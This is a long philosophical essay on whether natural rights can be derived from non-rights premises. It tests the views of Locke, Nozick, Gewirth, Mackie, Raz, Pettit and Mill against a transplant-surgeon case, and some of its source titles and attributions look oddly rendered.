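# Can Natural Rights Be Derived from Premises That Mention No Rights?

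## What is a natural right, and what would count as deriving one?

Natural rights are moral claims that people have whether or not any law grants them. John Locke argued in 1689 that people have rights to "life, liberty, and estate" before there is any government, and that these rights limit what a government may do. In 1776 Thomas Jefferson put "unalienable" rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness into the American Declaration of Independence. Most people today believe in something similar, which they usually call human rights.

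The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought the idea of natural rights was nonsense. In *The Shell Foundation Lectures, 1978-1979 Utilitarianism and Natural Rights*, the legal philosopher Hart recounts Bentham's view that all rights come from law, so a right without a law behind it is a contradiction, like "cold heat". Bentham's test of a good government was the general happiness. He founded modern utilitarianism, the view that rightness ultimately depends only on total welfare. Hart attributes the conflict between utilitarianism and natural rights to the structure of the two doctrines. Utilitarians add up everyone's happiness and seek the largest total, while believers in natural rights give priority to certain basic interests of each individual.

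It is not obvious how to get from the first doctrine to the second. Philosophers have tried, and others have tried to derive rights from agreement or from the evolution of behaviour and moral feeling. Whether any of them succeeded depends on what they were supposed to derive.

### Claim-rights

The word "right" covers several different relations. Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist, separated four of them, and most writers now use his scheme. The most important for natural rights is the claim-right, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) defines roughly as follows: A has a claim-right that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. Kramer, in *Legal Rights and Moral Rights*, gives the example of a debt. If John has a claim-right that Mary pay him £100, then Mary owes John a duty to pay it, and vice versa. The duty can also be to refrain from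 doing something, so a right against assault consists in everyone else's duty not to assault the holder.

Hohfeld's other three elements are privileges, powers and immunities. A privilege, or liberty, is the absence of a duty. Someone who finds a shell on a beach has a privilege to pick it up because she has no duty to leave it there. A power is the ability to change somebody's rights and duties, as a person does by making a promise. A person has an immunity when someone else lacks the power to change her rights or duties. For example, US citizens have an immunity against Congress imposing a duty to kneel daily before a cross, because Congress has no power to do so.

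These distinctions matter because an argument can start with one element and end with another without anyone noticing. In Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, an imagined condition in which people live together without government, everyone has an unlimited liberty of self-defence, but nobody has a claim-right against attack. A philosopher who shows that people without government would be free to defend themselves has therefore shown very little about what others owe them.

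The words "to A" in the definition matter because some duties are owed to nobody in particular. A rich person may have a duty to give to charity, for example. If she gives nothing she acts wrongly, but no single poor person can complain that she has wronged him. Breaking a duty owed to somebody wrongs that person, and normally calls for an apology or compensation. Becker (1980), in *Three Types of Rights*, describes a duty that concerns one person but that another can claim. I owe your friend a favour, and she asks me to help you. I now have a duty to help you, but the right is hers. Becker sees no way to tell from the form of the duty alone which of you holds the right, since you may both benefit when I perform it, so one has to look at why the duty exists.

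### What makes a right natural

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts rights by why people have them. Legal rights come from a society's laws, customary rights from local convention, and moral rights from moral reasons. Natural rights are the moral rights that humans have because of their nature. An arrested person's right to one phone call lasts as long as the rule that grants it. A right not to be tortured is natural if it would survive the repeal of every law against torture.

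Philosophers disagree about how much more the word should mean. L. W. Sumner, a contributor to Frey's *Utility and Rights* (1984), sets four conditions for a natural-rights theory. The theory must contain some rights; its basic moral principles must all be about rights; it must assign those rights to whoever has some natural property, meaning one that observers can detect and no institution confers; and it must hold that people discover the existence of these rights rather than construct it. Sumner went on to argue that no theory can meet all four conditions.

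The second condition seems to settle too quickly whether natural rights can be derived. If a natural right must be basic, it cannot follow from another moral principle, such as welfare or fairness, however good the argument. Frey, in an essay of his own, allows a broader sense in which a natural-rights theorist is anyone who believes in moral rights that exist before institutions and limit which institutions people should have. Becker is more permissive still. He calls a duty natural when one can justify it without appeal to any agreement or aim to create that particular duty. In a sense close to Frey's, which leaves the question open, a natural right is a moral right that people hold independently of law. Most defenders of natural rights trace them to human nature.

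### Foundational, derived and summary rights

Rights can differ in how they are justified. A foundational right has no deeper moral explanation. An example is Ronald Dworkin's right to equal concern and respect, which, as Frey points out, Dworkin affirms as an axiom and uses to derive other rights. A derived right has a deeper explanation in something that is not itself a right, such as welfare or agreement. (Becker's "derivative rights" are a narrower class, which one establishes by first establishing somebody's duty.) A summary right only reports a conclusion already reached on other grounds. If a hospital committee weighs every consideration, decides that a patient should get the next kidney, and then announces that she has a right to it, the announcement adds nothing to the case for giving it to her.

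One might suspect that every derived right is really a summary right, because if welfare explains the right, welfare alone seems to explain which acts are right. Frey raises a similar objection against utilitarians who want to keep rights. He calls rights that play no part in a theory's account of what makes acts right "appendage rights", and a change in human circumstances could make them dispensable.

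But a derived right need not be a mere summary of the reasons that explain it. Suppose that Anna promises to look after Ben's houseplants while he is away, and that the whole explanation of Ben's right is that people do better when they can rely on one another's word. On Thursday evening Anna doesn't feel like going. That would ordinarily be a good reason to stay at home, but her promise rules it out. The promise gives her what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz calls an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Such a reason need not be very important, and the plants can wait if Anna's daughter falls ill. Still, Ben's right changes what Anna may take into account, even though something else explains why he has it.

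A derived right can also leave duties behind when it is outweighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a starving man who eats a pie left to cool on a window sill. Perhaps he may eat it, but he still ought to apologise to the owner and pay for the pie if he can. A summary right could not explain the apology, because once everything had been weighed in the starving man's favour, the owner would have no right left for him to regret infringing. Judith Jarvis Thomson used this point against philosophers who write every exception into the definition of a right, so that rights never conflict.

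The example of the promise does not settle whether Anna, if she accepts the welfare explanation, can still treat Ben's right in this way when breaking her word would do slightly more good. Much of the dispute over utilitarian rights is about such cases.

### Three ways of justifying rights

Status theorists argue that because a person has a mind, a body and ends of her own, it is fitting that she have the main say over what others do to her. Warren Quinn, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes as a modern example, denies that this has anything to do with promoting welfare. He holds that respect for rights is good because people have rights, not the other way round. Robert Nozick's "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, also rest on status. Because the argument goes from the nature of the person to the right in a single step, the resulting rights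 are robust, but the step is hard to defend.

Instrumental theorists start with results worth having and work back to the rights that would bring them about. In the standard version, the results are good for society as a whole, and rights are rules that produce those results when people generally observe them. The classic example is John Stuart Mill, who defined a right as something society ought to defend a person in possessing. Some instrumental theorists don't add up benefits across people. Raz, for example, grounds a child's right to education in the child's own interest, provided that this interest is enough to put others under a duty. The usual objection to instrumental rights is that they are weak, since breaking them may sometimes produce the best results. A second objection is that predictions about results are so loose that a theorist can begin with the rights she likes and find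 a story that leads to them.

Contractual theorists ask what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Contractarians imagine people bargaining for their own advantage, while contractualists imagine people who seek fair terms, and ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. John Rawls put his imagined parties behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides morally irrelevant facts from them. Kramer observes that a philosopher could drop the imagined parties and build the same moral limits directly into her own reasoning. If so, some of the conclusions drawn from a fair agreement were already assumed in the description of fairness, and one has to check whether those assumptions include a right.

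### A test case and five tests

A surgeon has five patients who will die soon without transplants. Two need a kidney, two need a lung and one needs a heart. A healthy person whose organs would suit all of them comes in for a check-up. The surgeon could save the five by killing this person and transplanting the organs. No other organs will arrive in time, and nobody would ever find out. May the surgeon do it?

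Nearly everyone answers that the healthy person may not be killed to save the five, and many would add that this person has a right not to be killed. The killing is kept secret in the example to remove the fear and distrust that such killings would cause if people knew of them, which leaves only one death to weigh against five. The secrecy is artificial, and Frey notes that critics of utilitarianism are fond of bizarre cases. Anyone who claims to have derived a natural right to life should still be able to explain what protects the healthy person in this case.

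A derivation succeeds fully if it passes five tests:

1. The premises contain no right.
2. The resulting right holds before law.
3. The duty-bearer owes the duty to the holder of the right.
4. The right withstands ordinary gains in total good.
5. The right belongs to everyone who, on the usual view, has it.

The premises may include moral claims about what is good or fair, and even about duties, as long as these are not duties that one person owes to another. A claim-right and a duty owed to its holder entail each other, so "everyone owes everyone else a duty not to kill" already contains the right to life. The choice of facts can also introduce rights into the premises. Sumner asks which parts of human nature are supposed to support rights. An argument that appeals only to our ability to choose, or only to our need for food, may already presuppose a right to liberty or a right to subsistence.

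A right can hold before law and still depend on social practice. Becker describes duties that depend on conventions, although no convention was meant to create them. His example is parents' duties to their children, so far as these rest on what the institution of the family needs to survive. The second test rules out rights that only a legislature or a court could create, but it leaves open whether a right that depends on custom is natural enough to count.

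Many accounts of the transplant case get the direction of the surgeon's duty wrong. Suppose the objection to killing the healthy person is that frightened patients would stay away from hospitals. This is a real harm when the killing is public, but the duty it supports seems to be owed to future patients, even though it concerns how the surgeon treats the healthy person. Frey describes the same oddity in the classical utilitarian account of killing, which relies heavily on the effects on others and so seems to leave out the victim. To pass the third test, an account has to explain why the surgeon would wrong the healthy person.

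Hohfeld's definition specifies to whom a duty is owed but not how strong the duty is, which is why there can be a right to have one's houseplants watered. The transplant case sets a rough standard for strength: a right to life is too weak if it gives way to a net saving of four lives. The right need not be absolute. Thomas Nagel, who defends a status view, accepts that some evils are great enough to justify murdering an innocent person to prevent them. The fourth test also does not require a full side constraint, which is a limit that holds even when crossing it would prevent more crossings by others. The five patients are dying of disease, and nobody is violating their rights. Testing for a side constraint would require a different case, in which five people are about to be murdered and the surgeon can prevent it only by killing one.

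Who holds natural rights is partly disputed. Kramer includes all living human beings, future generations, many of the dead and most animals. Others think the function of a right is to give its holder control over someone else's duty, and they have trouble including even babies. The fifth test covers only the uncontroversial holders, who are all living human beings, including infants and people with severe mental disabilities. Even this is hard to satisfy for anyone who derives rights from bargains, because infants have nothing to offer in exchange.

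### Explaining a belief and justifying it

Suppose someone shows that human groups whose members respected one another's lives and possessions did better than groups whose members did not, and that this is why people now feel so strongly about rights. That would explain the belief but would not by itself give anyone a reason to hold it, because a false belief can be useful and spread for that reason. A surgeon who asked why she must not kill the healthy person would learn from this account where her reluctance came from, but not whether she should act on it.

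A different sort of explanation is easy to confuse with this one. In *Explaining Natural Rights*, Crowe (2009) assumes that people have natural rights and asks what it is about human beings that makes this possible. He reads Nozick as engaged in the same project, and stresses that Nozick did not try to prove that rights exist. Work of this kind can make a belief in rights more intelligible to those who already hold it, but it offers less to a sceptic because it assumes that rights exist.

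The gap between explaining and justifying also limits what sceptics can show. Bentham said, in Hart's paraphrase, that people speak of their natural rights when they wish to get their way without having to argue for it. No doubt some do, but even if this were true of everyone who claimed a natural right, it would be a fact about their motives, and the healthy person in the surgeon's waiting room might still have the right.

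## Why not take rights as the starting point?

Perhaps the healthy person has a right not to be killed, and nothing deeper explains why. Explanations have to stop somewhere, and some philosophers think that moral explanations can stop at rights. If they are correct, nobody needs to derive rights from welfare or agreement.

### Locke and Nozick

John Locke held that people in the state of nature may act and use their possessions as they see fit, within a "law of nature" that forbids them to harm one another in "life, health, liberty, or possessions". People may defend themselves and others, victims may recover compensation, and anyone may punish an offender in proportion to the offence. Locke's people therefore have enforceable claim-rights against attack, whereas Hobbes gave them only the liberty to defend themselves. Locke supported this with the theological claim that people are God's workmanship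 and so are not one another's to destroy. Most recent defenders of natural rights have wanted a reason that an atheist could accept.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick adopted Locke's natural rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and argued that they permit only a minimal state. The book opens with "Individuals have rights", and some readers conclude that he simply assumed them. According to the Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022), this is a careless reading, because Nozick does argue for them, though not until the third chapter.

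Nozick treats rights as side constraints. Pettit (2001), in *Non-consequentialism and Political Philosophy*, explains this with the example of free speech. Suppose that a fascist group, if the government lets it speak, will stir up so much hatred that minorities can no longer speak freely. A government that silences the group to protect speech overall is treating free speech as a goal, whereas one that treats free speech as a side constraint lets the group speak, even if the result is less free speech.

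Nozick preferred constraints because people are separate. Someone who puts up with a painful hour at the dentist gets healthier teeth in return. When a surgeon kills one person to save five, the person killed gets nothing in return, and there is no larger being made up of all six who benefits overall. Nozick thought side constraints express the Kantian principle that people are ends and not merely means. He guessed that people deserve such treatment because they can shape their lives according to an overall plan, and only a being who can do this can have a meaningful life.

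### Fittingness and inviolability

Quinn argues in fewer steps that it is fitting for a person to have the main say over herself. Her body and mind make her up, so whoever decides what happens to them decides what happens to her. Quinn calls any arrangement that denied her this say "a grave indignity". Frances Kamm argues in a similar way for free speech. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her, a right to speak may be the only appropriate way to treat people who have minds of their own and the means to express them. Denying one person the right would imply that these features are not enough to give it to anyone, which Kamm thinks is a mistake. Thomas Nagel calls the resulting status inviolability.

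These rights do well on most of the five tests. They hold before law, the surgeon owes the duty to the healthy person herself, and a net gain of four lives doesn't cancel it. Infants are harder, at least for Nozick, because a newborn cannot shape a life according to a plan. The main difficulty is the test that the premises contain no right, because having the main say over what others may do to one's body is already a bundle of claim-rights and powers. When Quinn calls this authority fitting, he is saying which rights go with which facts about people. He does not try to derive the rights from anything else.

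### Bentham's complaint

Bentham protested that the doctrine of natural rights was "from beginning to end so much flat assertion", and that its supporters laid down as a fundamental principle whatever was in dispute. Frey makes the same charge against recent writers who rest rights on intuition, self-evidence or stipulation. He observes that one interest group after another has claimed a right to what it wants, and that nobody has a method for settling such claims conclusively. Even Nagel admits that philosophers have found it extremely difficult to make the value of inviolability intelligible.

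Bentham also asserted his first principle, the principle of utility, and conceded that nobody could prove it, since a chain of proofs must begin somewhere. But an unproved starting point causes less trouble when people agree on what it implies. People who accept that individuals are inviolable still disagree about which rights individuals have. Nozick thought these include a right to whatever property one has legitimately acquired. Left-libertarians also believe in strong rights of self-ownership, but combine them with equal initial shares of the natural world. Neither side can settle this by repeating that its own list of rights is the fitting one.

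According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rowan Cruft tries to say more about why rights matter. He argues that basic rights are part of fellowship among all human beings, rather than a means to it, just as loyalty is part of friendship. Someone who cares about this fellowship therefore has a reason to recognise the rights. A sceptic could still ask why fellowship with strangers has to include rights and could not consist of general goodwill.

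### Gewirth's argument from need

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that he could answer the sceptic with logic. Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, restates an argument that he had set out at length in an earlier book. It concerns what anyone who acts for a purpose must accept from her own point of view, whatever her purposes are. The steps are roughly these:

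1. She regards her purposes as good, and she cannot pursue any purpose without freedom and well-being. So she must accept "I must have freedom and well-being."
2. Suppose she denies that she has a right to them.
3. Then she must deny that other people ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone, because a claim-right and a duty entail each other.
4. So she must accept that other people may take them away.
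5. So she must accept that she may be left without them.
6. But this contradicts "I must have freedom and well-being." She therefore has to accept that she has a right to them.

Gewirth calls this right prudential because so far it rests only on the agent's own needs. To turn it into a moral right, he asks on what ground she claims it. The only ground she can consistently give is that she is an agent with purposes. If she gave a narrower ground, such as her talent, she would have to admit that she would have no right without it, and he is supposed to have shown already that she cannot admit this. Since other people are also agents with purposes, she must grant them the same right.

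The weak point is the step from "I need this" to "others owe me this". Martin Golding, who wrote a commentary on Gewirth, said he could not grasp what a prudential right was. He also doubted that the last step produces a contradiction, because "I must have freedom" expresses a need and "others may take it away" expresses a moral permission. Gewirth answered that both statements use the same standard, the agent's own needs. He added that people can address a claim to those who don't accept it, as slaves do when they claim freedom from their masters.

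In a chess game, Carla can win only if her opponent, Dan, leaves a certain square open. From her point of view the square must stay open, but she can admit without contradiction that Dan is permitted to block it. Gewirth would say that winning at chess is optional, whereas freedom and well-being are necessary for everything Carla does. But a greater need doesn't seem to make it wrong for others to interfere. If two castaways have only enough water for one, each can think "I must have that water" and also that the other would do no wrong by drinking it first.

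Gewirth's point about using a single standard doesn't help. If "others may not interfere" is a statement about Carla's needs, it means interference would be bad for her. Dan can agree and still owe her nothing. If it is a statement about what Dan has reason to do, Carla's needs alone don't establish it. Slaves have a right to freedom, but it doesn't follow that needing freedom logically commits them to claiming that right.

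Gewirth also has an argument addressed to the amoralist, who refuses to use words like "right" and "duty". If her life is in danger and only one action will save her, she will agree that she ought to do it. Then, he says, she must agree that she ought to be free to do it, and so that other people ought not to stop her. Here too, an "ought" that rests on her purposes becomes an "ought" for people who may not share them.

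The second half of the argument works better. Someone who resents an attack as a wrong, and not just as bad luck, already believes that others owe her something. If her only reason is that she is a person with purposes, she must accept that she owes others the same. A surgeon who thinks nobody may cut her up for her organs can hardly deny her patient this protection. But the argument starts from a right the person already claims.

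Gewirth accepts that people who lack some of an agent's abilities have the rights he derives only in proportion to the abilities they have. Full rights belong to "all normal humans", so his theory does not meet the requirement that natural rights also belong to infants and people with severe mental disabilities.

### Are rights irreducible?

In *Dignity and Rights* (2025), Zylberman blames failures like this on the demand that rights be reduced to something simpler, though one could instead conclude that there are no natural rights. He thinks such reductions typically face a dilemma. Either the simpler thing is not enough to produce a right, or it is enough only because it already includes one.

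Interests illustrate the first half of the dilemma. You might benefit greatly if somebody tidied your office, but nobody owes you a duty to do it. And a friend who breaks a promise to eat with you at a restaurant you hate may do you a favour while violating your right. Counting only the interests that others have a duty to protect doesn't repair the account, because it assumes the rights we were trying to derive.

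Zylberman instead explains rights by their place in a network of concepts. He calls a concept fundamental when others depend on it and would be lost without it. He connects rights with dignity, which he understands as the worth a being has simply as a member of its kind. Merit, by contrast, depends on how well someone does something and allows comparisons between people. Rights specify how others must treat a being with dignity. Dignity exists before anyone recognises it, much as water can dissolve salt even if nobody ever adds any, but it is fully realised only when others respect it.

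Zylberman argues against eliminating rights by appealing to dignity, a kind of worth that calls for respect. Others owe this respect to the individual, and if they owe an individual a duty, that individual has a claim-right against them. So anyone who gives up natural rights also gives up the duty of respect, and with it any way of making sense of human dignity. Zylberman says that he is only sketching a case and cannot prove it.

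Because membership of a kind doesn't depend on ability, his account can include a two-year-old, which is an advantage over Gewirth's. But it has less force against someone who doubts that there are any natural rights, because concepts can depend on one another without applying to anything. The concepts of curses, hexes and counter-spells are connected in this way, and anyone who stops believing in curses has to give up counter-spells too. Bentham would similarly have been happy to give up natural dignity along with natural rights.

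There is also a difference between saying what a right is and saying why somebody has one. Ben's right that Anna water his plants is not the general benefit of keeping promises, and perhaps no definition in terms of benefits can capture it. But that benefit could still explain why he has the right. So even if Zylberman is correct that the concept of a right is irreducible, some or all natural rights could be derived.

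### Could all of morality rest on rights?

Mackie (1978), in *Can There Be A Right-Based Moral Theory?*, proposed a morality founded entirely on rights. He thought that people invent morality, and he recommended inventing one whose central principle is each person's right to keep choosing how to live.

He developed the proposal in an essay for Frey's collection, starting from the popular idea that everyone should have "a fair go". His list includes rights to life, health, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, to the products of one's own labour, and to an equal share of natural resources. Any of these rights can be overridden when they conflict. Only the right to equal respect in the procedures for settling conflicts can be absolute. Those procedures should ensure, as far as possible, that one person's rights are not infringed more than another's.

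Mackie was arguing with the utilitarian R. M. Hare, who held that to make a moral judgment one must imagine being each affected person in turn and give equal weight to all their preferences. Hare inferred that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total satisfaction of preferences. Mackie denied that this follows. A young woman planning her life might reject a plan that would make her wretched for five years, even if later happiness would outweigh the misery. Objecting is even more reasonable when the misery is Smith's and the happiness is Jones's, because Jones's happiness does not benefit Smith.

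This is a good objection to adding up satisfactions without regard to who has them, but it doesn't show that people have rights. One could respond to it by giving extra weight to the worst off, without supposing that anyone owes anyone anything. Mackie gets rights because he counts a fair go as a right, though a vague one, from the beginning. It is also unclear what he would tell the surgeon. If the right to life is only a right not to be killed, the five patients' rights are not at stake and the healthy person is safe. If it includes a right to be kept alive, six people's rights conflict, and the surgeon has no way to spread the loss evenly.

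Joseph Raz argues in the same collection that rights cannot be the whole foundation of morality. He takes a right to be an interest important enough to put others under a duty, so a morality built only on rights can have only rights and duties at its base. Yet people ought to do many things that they have no duty to do. If your neighbour is locked out, you ought to let him use your phone, but you have no duty to. You do have a duty to saw off a branch that hangs over his garden if you promised to do it this week, though this may matter less than lending him the phone. A rights-only theory also has trouble with generosity beyond the call of duty and with virtues that people value for their own sake, such as the honesty of an exemplary person who takes more care not to mislead others than duty requires.

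A defender of such a theory can still make room for these things by saying that they help people respect rights. Raz replies that this mistakes why they matter. He also draws an objection from Mackie's own ideal of a self-chosen life. To choose her life, a person needs worthwhile options, and many of these exist only in certain kinds of society. One can design buildings alone on an island, but being an architect requires a recognised profession. A society with such professions is good for everyone who might choose among them, but no single person's interest is enough to put everyone else under a duty to maintain it. So Mackie's ideal seems to depend on goods to which no individual has a right. Some duties also seem to correspond to no right. Raz thinks the owner of a Van Gogh has a duty not to destroy it, although she owes this to nobody.

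One could limit the claim to the part of morality that restricts what people may do in pursuit of their own aims. Raz rejects this division because he thinks people learn what they owe others and what makes their own lives worthwhile from the same values. He admits that his considerations fall short of proof, and some of them depend on his definition of a right. In any case, he thinks rights are among morality's several foundations, which is all the healthy person needs.

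### Why constraints and not goals?

Pettit is a consequentialist, which means he thinks rightness ultimately depends only on how good the outcomes are. He raises two problems for anyone who starts from rights. The treatment problem is to explain why people should treat rights as constraints on their own conduct rather than as goals to promote. The selection problem is to explain why they should treat these principles, rather than others, as constraints.

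The treatment problem is especially serious for governments. A private person can rarely prevent several assaults by committing one, but a government can often expect to prevent violence by locking up dangerous people who have not yet done anything. If the right not to be locked up without cause is important, why shouldn't the government violate it a few times to prevent many worse violations?

A common answer is that no government can be trusted with such a power, because officials would abuse it and there would be more violations in the end. This may well be true, but it is an argument about consequences, so it supports the constraint only as long as the constraint reduces violations. The arguments that citizens feel more secure under a government that never makes exceptions, or that keeping to the rule symbolises respect for them, also appeal to consequences. Pettit accepts constraints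 on such grounds, and he defends some himself as a way to protect people from domination. But a rights theorist who relies on these grounds is no longer treating the right as foundational, because she is deriving it from something else.

Nozick instead appeals to the separateness of persons. Pettit agrees that people are separate and that inviolability matters greatly to them. But he argues that if it matters that nobody violate a person's rights, it matters whoever the violator would be. A government that violates one person's rights may damage her chance of a meaningful life, but it may save the same chance for several others. Pettit thinks Nozick has shown why rights are important, but not why one should respect them when violating some would better protect rights overall. In his view, anyone who appeals to intuition at this point is refusing to join the debate.

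Another argument starts from a permission. Most people think that the healthy person need not volunteer her organs, even though doing so would save more lives than would be lost. If she may refuse, it seems absurd that the surgeon may take them anyway. But a permission to refuse is only a privilege, which gives nobody else a duty to leave her alone. The argument needs the further premise that she may refuse because her body is hers to control, which is close to Quinn's starting point.

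I think the rights theorist's best answer is to question what Pettit means by importance. He treats respect for rights as a good that the world can contain more or less of. For Quinn, rights come first, and a person with a claim-right has a claim about what someone else does. The healthy person's claim against the surgeon is that the surgeon not kill her. If five other people are about to be murdered, their claims are against the murderers. They may also have a claim to the surgeon's help, but it would be strange if this included a claim that the surgeon kill somebody for them.

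Kamm and Nagel add that people's status depends on what others may do to them, not only on what actually happens. If the surgeon may kill one person to prevent five murders, then everyone, including those who are never killed, is a person whom others may kill to prevent enough murders. This argument shows only that a constraint is a coherent way to express respect for each person, and that doing so is different from protecting as many people as possible. It doesn't show that people are inviolable because it would be better if they were, which would be wishful thinking and another appeal to good results.

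None of this would persuade Pettit, because someone who believes that every value is something to promote will think the same of inviolability. But that belief is part of what the two sides disagree about. The rights theorist has no independent proof that rights are constraints, and Pettit has not shown that she contradicts herself.

### Why these rights?

The selection problem is hardest to solve for property. Locke said that people could take things from nature if they left "enough and as good" for others, but this condition has several possible interpretations. Nozick pointed out that there are also many possible forms of ownership. A group might own land together, or two people might control it in alternate years. Nothing about human nature seems to pick out one of these systems.

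Nozick lists advantages of private property. It puts resources in the hands of people who can use them efficiently, lets inventors experiment without asking a committee, and gives unpopular people more than one possible employer. He says that in his theory these facts only help interpret Locke's condition and are not a utilitarian justification of property. Pettit finds it natural to go further and choose the whole system by its effects. He thinks rights to life and liberty raise the same problem, since they also come in many versions. Free speech, for example, often protects lies in a political campaign but not in a courtroom, and it is not clear how a theory of status could explain the difference.

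A rights theorist can reply that, if people have natural rights, she is trying to find out which ones they have, not choosing principles as a legislature chooses laws, and that facts about people may be evidence. This reply works fairly well for rights over the body. A national lottery that assigned healthy people's organs to the sick might save many lives, but it would give others control over part of a person, and Quinn's argument counts against it whatever its effects. The reply is much less convincing for land, because land is not part of anyone. So the rights theorist does best to claim a core of rights over one's own body and mind and concede that much of the detail, and most of property law, needs some other justification, even though this gives up much of what Locke and Nozick wanted.

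### Catastrophe

Suppose killing one innocent person is the only way to save a million. Few people, even among those who would forbid the transplant, think the killing would be wrong. Nagel's status view allows for such cases, and Nozick left open an exception for "catastrophic moral horror". But if the good of saving five lives doesn't count against the right, why does the good of saving a million?

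One could accept the unwelcome implications and say that rights are absolute. One could also say that a right holds only up to some threshold, but then at some point a single additional life seems to make it permissible to violate the right. If it is wrong to kill one person to save 9,999 but permissible to kill her to save 10,000, the last life has an importance that the others lacked. A vague threshold would avoid an exact number, but it would not explain why there is a threshold at all.

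A right to life could work like Anna's promise, which rules out some reasons for staying at home but not her daughter's illness. The right would stop ordinary gains, such as a net saving of four lives, from justifying a killing, but preventing a disaster could still justify one. A consequentialist constraint, by contrast, depends entirely on whether it produces the best results. Pettit, who notes that Nozick saw a distinction of this kind, doesn't claim to have refuted it.

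A right can also matter even after a catastrophe overrides it. Someone who killed one person to save a million would still have wronged her, and might owe her family compensation, just as the starving man owes compensation for the pie.

But something has to determine which reasons the right excludes, and the fact that a person's body is her own doesn't seem to do it. The natural explanation is that beyond some point respecting the right leaves other people too badly off. If so, their welfare has moral weight that doesn't come from the right. A theorist who accepts this can still hold that rights are foundational, as Raz does, but not that they are the only foundation. She also has to explain why five lives are too few, and the nature of the healthy person alone doesn't seem to explain that.

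## How did Mill get rights out of general happiness?

John Stuart Mill thought that other people's welfare explains why anyone has a right, as well as where that right ends. He accepted Bentham's standard, the general happiness, but did not share his contempt for moral rights. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. He based this conclusion on utility rather than a natural right to liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* quotes a passage in which he gives up any help from "the idea of abstract right as a thing independent of utility" and explains that he means utility in a broad sense, based on "the permanent interests of man as a progressive being". He still had to show that utility could support rights, which he tried to do in the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861).

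### The argument

Mill starts from what people call unjust. They object when someone takes what belongs to another by law, withholds what another has a moral right to, treats people worse than they deserve, breaks faith, or plays favourites where favour has no place. He looks for what these cases have in common, and his argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. An act is wrong only if whoever does it ought to suffer some sanction, which may be legal punishment, other people's disapproval or a guilty conscience.
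2. A wrong act is unjust if it has an identifiable victim, whom Mill calls an "assignable person".
3. Injustice violates the victim's right. To have a right to something is to have a valid claim on society to protect one's possession of it, by law or by education and opinion.
4. Society ought to protect a person's possession of something when general utility requires it.
5. After food, security is everyone's most vital interest. Without it, anyone stronger could take away all of a person's other goods at any moment.
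6. Nobody can have security unless society provides protection without interruption. So general utility requires society to stop people from hurting one another and from wrongfully interfering with one another's freedom.
7. So people have rights against such treatment, and these rights are much more binding than ordinary considerations of usefulness.

Justice differs from duties such as charity, which people owe to nobody in particular, because an injustice must have a victim. Lyons (1982) points out in *Benevolence and Justice in Mill* that Mill thought justice important but warned against treating it as the whole of morality.

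Mill illustrates his definition of a right with two incomes. A man who earns three hundred pounds a year in a profession has a right to compete fairly for that income but no right to the income itself, because society need not guarantee that he earns it. A man who owns ten thousand pounds of stock paying three per cent has a right to three hundred pounds a year, because society has taken on an obligation to pay him.

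On this account people can have rights that their society ignores, because rights depend on what society ought to protect. Hart (1980), in *Derechos naturales*, an essay on Bentham and Mill, notes that Mill avoided the phrase "natural right" but thinks Mill's universal rights are natural in every sense that matters, because nobody made them, they don't depend on recognition, and they reflect features of human nature. They also belong to infants, who need security at least as much as adults do. Gewirth's argument had trouble including infants because it started from the abilities of an agent.

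Mill did not think that rights were absolute. He says it may be a duty to steal food or medicine to save a life, or to kidnap the only qualified doctor and force him to help. People usually say that such an act is not unjust in that case, and Mill calls this a "useful accommodation of language" because it saves them from admitting that an injustice can be praiseworthy. But if a starving man does the owner no injustice by stealing a pie, it is hard to see why he should pay for it later, since he seems to have nothing to make up for.

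### The feeling of justice

People usually get angrier when they learn that a court has knowingly convicted an innocent man than when they learn of a wasteful policy. Many philosophers took this as evidence that justice is separate from usefulness. Mill replied that the origin of a feeling doesn't settle whether people ought to obey it. Even if the sense of justice were an instinct, reason might have to correct it. Animal instincts sometimes prompt people to act wrongly, and an instinct for making judgments could also prompt them to judge wrongly.

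He then explains the feeling without supposing that it detects anything. It combines a desire to punish someone who has done harm with a belief that the harm has a definite victim. The desire to punish grows out of self-defence and sympathy. Other animals also strike back at whatever hurts them or their young. But humans can sympathise with all other people, and even with all sentient beings, and are intelligent enough to see that a threat to everyone's security is a threat to their own. So they come to resent injuries to strangers.

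Mill sees nothing moral in the desire to retaliate, because by itself it makes people resent anything they dislike. A shopkeeper may be as angry at a competitor who sells better bread as at a vandal who breaks his window. His anger becomes moral when he feels it only about harms that society has a common interest in preventing, which include the broken window but not the better bread. He need not be thinking about society at the time, but he must feel that he is standing up for a rule that benefits others as well as himself.

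This explains the feeling, but Mill needs a further argument to show that people should not treat it as a guide to justice on its own. He points out that it leads people to conflicting conclusions. Some think punishment is just only when it is for the offender's own good, others only when it protects the rest of society. The reformer Robert Owen thought punishment was never just, because criminals do not make their own characters. Each side appeals to a principle that nearly everyone accepts. People disagree in the same way about whether a cooperative should pay its more talented workers more. Mill concludes that only social utility can settle such questions.

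Disagreement about what is just can't by itself favour utility, because Mill admits that people disagree as fiercely about what is useful. There might also be several true principles of justice that conflict, with no deeper principle to rank them.

Mill's own distinction causes trouble for the last step of his argument too. He says that feelings about security are so much more intense than feelings about other useful things that the difference in degree becomes a difference in kind, and the claim to security appears to have an "absoluteness". This may be good psychology, but if a natural feeling can be mistaken, feeling that a right is absolute is no evidence that it is, and the right's strength has to come from the importance of security itself.

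### Does Mill judge each act by its results?

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill writes that actions are "right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness". This sounds like act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the available act that best promotes the general happiness. If that is what Mill meant, the surgeon should kill the healthy person, as long as nobody finds out. The fifth chapter suggests a different view, because there the wrongness of an act depends on whether people ought to punish it.

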